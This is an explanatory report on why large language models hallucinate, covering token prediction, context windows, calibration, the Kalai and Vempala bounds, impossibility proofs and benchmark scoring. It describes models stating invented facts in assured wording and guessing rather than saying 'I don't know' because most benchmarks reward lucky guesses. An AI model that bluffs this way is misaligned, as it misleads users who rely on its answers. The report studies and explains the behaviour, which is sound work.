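# Hallucination and limited context windows in large language models, and what they mean for safe deployment

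## What hallucination and a context window are

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many programs that write software, search case law or summarize records. All large language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce false or unsupported statements in the same assured wording as true ones. Each also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once.

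When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledged that the model could still hallucinate, had a limited context window and did not learn from experience, even though it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. On OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which aimed to provoke errors, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI still advised great care where mistakes could have serious consequences, and suggested human review, extra source text in the prompt, or avoiding high-stakes uses altogether. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) includes hallucination among the weaknesses that recur across generations. OpenAI reported lower hallucination rates for GPT-5 but did not claim to have solved the problem.

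### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word such as "cat", or a piece of a longer word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says that a token is about four characters for Gemini models, so 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 English words.

Suppose someone types a question. The software splits the text into tokens and feeds them to the network, which computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: if token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j. The software picks one token, often by a weighted draw in which likelier tokens win more often. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end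 of the answer, or when the answer reaches a length limit. For a question x, the probability of an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop checks whether a finished sentence is true. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". After "Her birthday is", if the model has not learned the date, the probability spreads over many dates, and the loop still picks one. The model avoids guessing only if a phrase like "I don't know" has become likely at that point.

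### Knowledge in the weights and text in the window

The probabilities depend on two things. The first is the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Facts that appear often in that text leave a trace in the weights, though nobody can read them directly from there. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further to turn the raw predictor into an assistant.

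In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, which is what OpenAI meant by saying that GPT-4 does not learn from experience. A model's knowledge therefore generally ends at a cutoff date before its release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. The gap is shorter now. The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists that OpenAI model with a release date of November 17, 2026 and a knowledge cutoff of May 18.

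The model also draws on whatever text is in its context window at that moment. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text on which the company trained the model. The weights are like what a student remembers in an exam, and the text in the window is like the pages on the desk when the exam is open-book. That text can supply information the weights lack, such as yesterday's news or a private contract, but it can also contradict them. If a user pastes in a new price list and the old prices appeared often in the training data, the model may give either the new price or the old one.

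### Two kinds of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. When the company's researchers asked a popular chatbot what one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, had called his doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. These are factuality errors, statements that conflict with real-world facts, and they include invented references. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked the chatbot about it. The answer included citations and was plausible enough that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon existed.

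A faithfulness error is a mismatch between the model's output and the text it was given. For example, a user might paste in a lease with a 60-day notice period and ask for a summary, and the model might write 30 days. The model didn't need general knowledge about leases to get this right, because the correct number was in its context window. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction between factuality and faithfulness to earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who also count departures from the user's instructions as faithfulness errors.

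Either error can occur without the other. If the summary adds that the landlord's company was founded in 1987, and the lease doesn't include that information, the addition is unfaithful even if 1987 is correct. A model can also repeat a mistake in its source exactly, which makes its output faithful but wrong. OpenAI noted a similar problem in GPT-4, which could be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from a user.

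Older research on automatic summarization and translation distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text (30 days instead of 60), from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor rules out (the founding year). Both are faithfulness errors in this report's terms.

Definitions of hallucination also differ in borderline cases, which matters when comparing published rates. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* counts "unjustified" statements as hallucinations, along with incorrect and invented ones. Under that definition, but not OpenAI's, a model that guesses a birthday and happens to be right has still hallucinated.

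### Slips, misconceptions and lies

A hallucination differs from a typing error. OpenAI observes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a parenthesis open, because spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns. A false dissertation title comes out correctly spelled and in the right style for its field. Readers use such polish to judge a human writer's care, but they can learn very little from it about whether a model's claim is true.

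Repeating a common misconception is a harder case. TruthfulQA tests for this by pairing questions with attractive false answers. GPT-4 avoided the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley, who was not an actor's son, instead of Perkins. Such answers are factuality errors and, under a broad definition, also hallucinations. Unlike Kalai's three dissertation titles, however, they have a source in what people wrote, either because the misconception was repeated many times or because two words appeared together so often that the model associates them. An invented answer tends to change when the question is asked again, whereas a learned misconception stays the same. Terven and colleagues point out that methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers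 can therefore miss learned misconceptions.

To lie, a speaker must internally represent a statement as false and make it anyway, normally in order to deceive. A model that gives three different wrong titles for one dissertation seems to have no stored title, and its answers give no sign that it is withholding the right one. This example doesn't rule out that models sometimes lie, but a false statement alone isn't enough to show that one did. That requires evidence about what the model represented internally, or at least about whether it produces the true answer under other conditions.

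Critics have disliked the word "hallucination" for years, partly because in medicine it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the usage appalling because it humanizes software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. One alternative is "confabulation", the medical term for when patients fill gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive, which is arguably a closer fit. Terven and colleagues describe work in which Farquhar and colleagues use that term only for arbitrary wrong answers, which change when the question is asked again. Another alternative is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that this describes the output of language models, including true statements, which they consider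 true only by accident.

### Calibration

Whether "indifferent" is fair depends partly on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance of rain, about 20 percent of the days they give a 20 percent chance, and so on. A single day can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and a dry day after a 70 percent forecast is not a mistake.

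OpenAI ran the same check on GPT-4 with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Its researchers grouped the answer options by the probability the model assigned to them and counted how many in each group were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities nearly matched the share of correct answers. After post-training they matched much less closely, which made them a worse guide to when the model was wrong. Post-training also brought large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects attractive falsehoods. The pretrained GPT-4 had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test.

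This result counts against the strong form of the "bullshit" charge. A system whose probabilities track its own accuracy contains some information about what is likely to be true, even if its sentences do not convey it. The charge describes the model's wording better than its computation, since a reader sees "The notice period is 30 days" whether the model gave that number a probability of 0.95 or 0.35.

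Calibration is also a weaker property than accuracy. A model that assigns 25 percent to each of four options, and is right a quarter of the time, is calibrated but useless as a source of answers. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a question in Māori, where a small model that has learned no Māori can output "I don't know", while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its Māori is.

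### What fills a context window

The name suggests a limit on what a user may paste in, but the window covers a good deal more. Anthropic counts everything in a request towards it:

- the developer's standing instructions and the definitions of any tools the model can use
- every earlier message in the conversation, from both sides
- documents and images
- the results that tools return, such as web pages or the output of a program
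- the answer itself, along with any reasoning the model writes out before it.

Each exchange is added to the input for the next, so a long chat fills the context window even if every message is short. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can fill it with file contents and test results without further human input.

According to OpenAI's launch page, the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens. At 75 words per 100 tokens, a 5,000-word report takes up about 6,700 tokens. If a user pasted one in and the instructions took another 500, about 1,000 tokens, or 750 words, were left for the question, the answer and any follow-up. OpenAI also offered a limited group of customers a version with a window of 32,768 tokens, which it put at about 50 pages.

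Leading models in late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, split into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. TrustList gives the same limits for the newer frontier model that OpenAI presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens in its chat product, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, and the software vendor AI Toolbox lists its window as 1,048,576 tokens for input and output together.

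| Model | Year | Context window in tokens | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard | 2023 | 8,192 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, limited access | 2023 | 32,768 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | TrustList |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 1,048,576 | AI Toolbox |

The context window grew 128-fold from the standard GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages by OpenAI's 2023 conversion and 2,500 by Anthropic's, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. These window sizes are maximums, and long inputs cost more to process. The maximum can also depend on the product. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a million tokens in its coding tool and half that in chat. When a conversation nears the limit, the chat product replaces earlier messages with a summary, so the model may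 no longer have the exact wording of something the user wrote earlier.

### When a fact is in neither place

Suppose a user asks a model what notice period a company's contract with a supplier requires. The contract is private, so the model's weights almost certainly do not contain the answer. If the contract is in the context window, the model can find the number there. If nobody put it there, or a summary has replaced the page that states the notice period, the model can only abstain or guess. "30 days" would be a fluent and believable guess because it is a common term in contracts.

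A larger context window has room for the contract, but the text still has to be put there. Many assistants now have a search tool that can fetch it, but if the search finds nothing, the model must again either abstain or guess. Most tests that developers use to compare models give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", which encourages guessing. OpenAI puts the chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly at 1 in 365, and a wrong guess looks just like a date the model has learned.

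## Why training on text produces false statements

Some false statements come directly from the training text. Web pages repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a model that learns to predict web pages picks up some of them. Cleaner text would help with those, but it would not stop a model from making up a little-known person's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proves that pretraining creates pressure towards errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

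The claim needs a proof because some models never make errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only copies sentences from error-free training text. But these models predict new text poorly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. The proof shows that a good predictor will generally make errors on facts it could not have learned.

### Telling valid statements from errors

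The proof compares writing text with the simpler task of labelling a finished text as valid or as an error, which Kalai and colleagues call the "Is it valid?" problem. Writing is roughly at least as hard as labelling, because a model that produces only valid statements has in effect already separated them from the errors.

The set of all plausible texts can be split into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, with |V| and |E| denoting the number of texts in each. An answer of "I don't know" belongs to V. Half of the examples in the labelling test come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

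Some texts are easy to classify as valid or as errors. A model that has learned English spelling can tell that "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error, even if it has seen neither. In another pair from the paper, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error. Nothing in the wording separates these two, so the model has to guess unless the training text included the fact.

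A language model can classify the texts in this test without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each one exactly 1/|E|. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that this rule labels wrongly.

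### Theorem 1

For any language model, and any error-free source of training text, Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a generated text is an error. The factor of 2 reflects how the test is made up. A labeller with no information gets about half of the examples wrong, whereas a writer with no information gets nearly everything wrong.

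The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those same texts occur in the source of the training text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since δ compares only the totals at a single threshold.

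For example, suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible statements of one woman's birthday, and the model has not learned the date. It gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels all of them as errors. This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

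Now suppose the training source always states the date, but the model always answers "I don't know" and so makes no errors. The misclassification rate is still 1/2, because the model gives the true date no probability. But δ has risen to 1, because the model puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the source. The right-hand side of the inequality is now below zero, so the error rate can be zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that does not hallucinate, but not one that is calibrated and makes few errors while being unable to tell true from false.

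### Why the theorem holds

The proof deals separately with texts above the threshold and texts below it.

Above the threshold, the labelling rule's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each with a probability greater than the threshold, 1/|E|. They therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's misclassification rate.

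Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the rule calls errors. If such texts make up 30% of the training source, they make up 15% of the test, because only half of the test comes from that source. A calibrated model must also generate texts from below the threshold about 30% of the time. Very little of that 30% can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it is therefore errors, which is again twice the 15%. The term |V|/|E| allows for the valid texts, and δ allows for imperfect calibration.

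This matters in practice only if δ is small for real models. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes it towards zero. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p(x) over the training text, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. One way to adjust the model is to multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At a factor of 1, the slope of the average loss with respect to that factor has size exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training has not reached an optimum.

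That argument is about well-trained models in general and doesn't guarantee a small gap for any particular one. But it fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, although that test used multiple-choice questions and a different measure.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Theorem 1 does not specify how large the misclassification rate is, but Kalai and colleagues could work it out for one type of fact. They call a fact arbitrary if its answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays are close to this, because knowing a thousand of them does not help predict another.

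Let N be the number of training examples about such facts. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. If ten sentences give Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice, and two more people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10. According to Theorem 3, any training method produces a model that satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

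error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, and ln is the natural logarithm. The third term allows for chance variation in which facts the training text included.

Suppose 20% of birthday examples are singletons and N is 100 million. For birthdays 2/min|E| is 2/364, or 0.55%. The square root of N is 10,000 and 6 ln N is about 110.5, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 1.46%. A calibrated model must then get at least 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18%, of birthday questions wrong. With fewer examples the guarantee weakens fast:

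| Training examples N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (−70.8%) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

At 10,000 examples the bound is negative. An error rate can't be below zero, so the bound gives no information, and the model may still make many errors. The paper's rule of thumb, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, is an approximation for very large N. The 20% is an illustration, and nobody measured it. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training text, so they usually cannot compute its singleton rate.

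### The link to the Good–Turing estimate

In the proof of Theorem 3, the model's errors come from questions whose answers never appear in the training text. Singletons, the facts that appear there only once, indicate how common such questions are. The theorem does not claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong.

The singleton rate, the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next example from the same source is about something new. Statisticians call that chance the missing mass. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one of N examples is removed at random, the rest lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once, so the chance of this is the singleton rate. A fresh example is much like the removed one, so it has about the same chance of being new. With 100 million examples,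 the standard guarantee puts the estimate within 0.06 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

The rest of the proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A trained model cannot depend on answers that were absent from its training text, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. On average, the labelling rule is wrong half the time on these questions, whatever labels it gives. Theorem 1 doubles this error, so the error rate is at least roughly the missing mass.

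The supplement also gives a calibrated method that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training text, including the singletons. For the remaining questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example with N at 100 million, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, compared with the minimum of 18.0%.

More text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in many collections of data, the share of items appearing exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text, which would tend to turn some repeated facts into singletons.

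That earlier paper introduced the connection to Turing's estimate, in a simpler setting without questions or abstentions. Its example of an arbitrary fact is a post that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear once, a calibrated model that generates posts of this type should make up about half of them. With 99% probability over the training text, its simplest bound is

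hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × facts/possible hallucinations − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here compares the model with the training source at every level of probability, whereas δ in the 2026 paper needs only one threshold.

### Errors that come from a poor model

Other errors concern facts that do follow a pattern, but one the model has failed to capture. OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper gives the example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Anyone who can spell the word can work out that the answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

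The *Nature* paper gives an older example, in which the model's short context window causes the errors. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. The example uses two unfinished sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but a trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If these are the only two endings and the model picks "her" 70% of the time, it is wrong on 30% of the "She" sentences and 70% of the "He" sentences, which averages to 50%. Any other percentage gives the same average. No amount of training text fixes this, but a window long enough to include "She" or "He" does.

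The 2025 version lists further causes that can occur together with these. Some answers are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says. Other questions differ a lot from anything in the training text, so certain models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

### Why invented references do not fit neatly

Made-up citations are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton rate explains them poorly. People publish articles to publicize their work, so a title tends to appear on the author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should therefore be singletons, so the minimum error rate from Theorem 3 should be close to zero.

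This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Kalai and Vempala had similarly proposed limited capacity, since a network has to fit many other types of information into the same weights. They concluded that looking titles up in a database could help, even if the database contained only titles from the training text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tested them.

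The question itself may also contribute to false statements. Kalai and Vempala note that a made-up prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named…" may have no true continuation. Requests for references can have the same problem. When Teresa Kubacka asked ChatGPT about a phenomenon she had invented, no real article could have supported its answer.

### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

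The first experiment used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, movie, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 rows, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted a generated row as a hallucination if it was not in their set of true facts. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

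The effect was in the predicted direction, but the hallucination rate was only about half of the singleton share. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data, so they rely on the direction of the effect rather than a formula.

They then deliberately increased the model's miscalibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This cut hallucinations in half in some cases. The model became overconfident about the facts in those examples, so it produced them more often and uncertain statements less often.

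The second experiment used 10,000 artificial biographies, with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer, to further train four existing language models (two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2). The share of biographies that appeared once in the training data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower shares again went with fewer hallucinations. In the smaller T5 model, at a share of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%, while the accuracy of its answers to direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucinations stayed high.

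In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repetition at the end of training made hallucinations worse, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current chatbots, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for them, if either is. All four models are also tiny by today's standards. The study is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but only weak evidence of how much it contributes to a modern chatbot's error rate. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts when they aren't relevant.

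### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala caution in the paper that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, although this makes the model less calibrated.

A stronger claim comes from the theory of computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a model as hallucinating if its output differs from the single correct output for at least one possible input. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. Put all the models in a numbered list, do the same with all possible questions, and write down every model's answer to every question. Then construct a set of correct answers by contradicting the first model on the first question, the second model on the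 second, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions it looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, and a small change to it makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. This holds regardless of how the models work or how much data they trained on.

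The result is correct, but it relies on a set of correct answers constructed so that the models will get some of them wrong. It shows that no model can learn every possible set of correct answers from examples. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about notice periods or birthdays, or that it must be wrong about them at all. Xu and colleagues also say the theorem no longer applies once a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

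A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. A chatbot that failed only on questions longer than a million words would do so, and hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proves that enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. "Enough" could be an enormous amount. The proof assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions relate, so in effect the data would have to cover nearly every question that users are likely to ask. Still, the result undermines the inference from "infinitely many" to "common", which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes when it uses diagonalization to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

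A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but they add that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) treats even silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a hallucination. If a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, "I don't know" is not one, however unhelpful it may be.

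*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some fields, a program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some questions that have an answer. Take a formal system of mathematics that is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some statements in it have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. It could search for a proof or a disproof, but for a statement that has neither, the search would never end. This limit disappears in simpler fields, such as arithmetic with only addition, and it is a worst case that doesn't predict how often a chatbot needs to abstain.

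Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a similar trade-off from the statistical side. They show that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model cannot avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. If it ever produces a statement from outside its training text, it will, with high probability, sometimes produce a false one. This result assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption fits birthdays but not sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

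For arbitrary facts, a model can therefore only use what it has learned, look up the answer, or say "I don't know". In a December 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote both the 2023 and 2026 papers, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero, but that in practice current tests encourage guessing.

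## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation came from. The limits of pretraining explain why a model may lack the right answer, but not why it still makes one up after post-training, when developers have tried to remove such errors and "I don't know" would be acceptable. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score their models.

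### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. On 10,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that picked dates at random would score about 27 points and make about 9,973 false statements. A model that always abstained would make no false statements but would score zero and rank lower.

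The general proof assumes that a model taking a test doesn't have the answer key, but that every possible key accepts at least one response other than an abstention. Since there are finitely many plausible responses, at least one has some chance of being right, and its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know". Web search and larger models reduce the number of uncertain questions, but some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and the scoring still favours a guess on those.

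OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers use scores to choose between training data, designs and algorithms. A technique that makes a model abstain more will look worse if the model loses points it would have gained from lucky guesses. This is a plausible account of how companies work, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how strong the effect is.

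### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four leaderboards that they considered influential in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR | Answer multiple-choice questions | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | None |
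| BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 kinds of task with a fixed answer | None |
| IFEval | Write text that obeys instructions, such as using no commas | None |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions | None |
| WildBench | Respond to real user chats | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, may score an honest "I don't know" lower than a hallucination. Its grading instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. Language models that grade answers also sometimes accept long wrong ones as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

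Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error next to its accuracy score, but that error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

The sample is small, and Kalai and colleagues picked it by hand. One of the leaderboards comes from HELM, a much larger collection of hundreds of tests, and in some of those "I don't know" is the right answer. But the choice was reasonable, because Google and OpenAI have quoted results from several of the same benchmarks when presenting new models. Some scoring has begun to change. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

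### Two models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on all of them twice, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
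|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. It gives about 200 more right answers, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. If the scoring deducted even a tenth of a point for each error, GPT-5-mini would rank first.

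GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when told to guess, so its lower accuracy without that instruction had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. That suggests that about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong.

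OpenAI published slightly different SimpleQA figures in 2025, but they show the same pattern, with error rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for the small GPT-5 model.

### The price of a wrong answer

An obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

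p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 1/2 when L = 1, 3/4 when L = 3, and 9/10 when L = 9. The table shows the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
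| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A test can apply the same rule by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model again gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from every score and dividing by 0.25 gives the version with L = 3. Terven and colleagues use another scale, where for a threshold of 85% a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. They caution that such a rule gives a model an incentive to answer only above the threshold but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right accurately.

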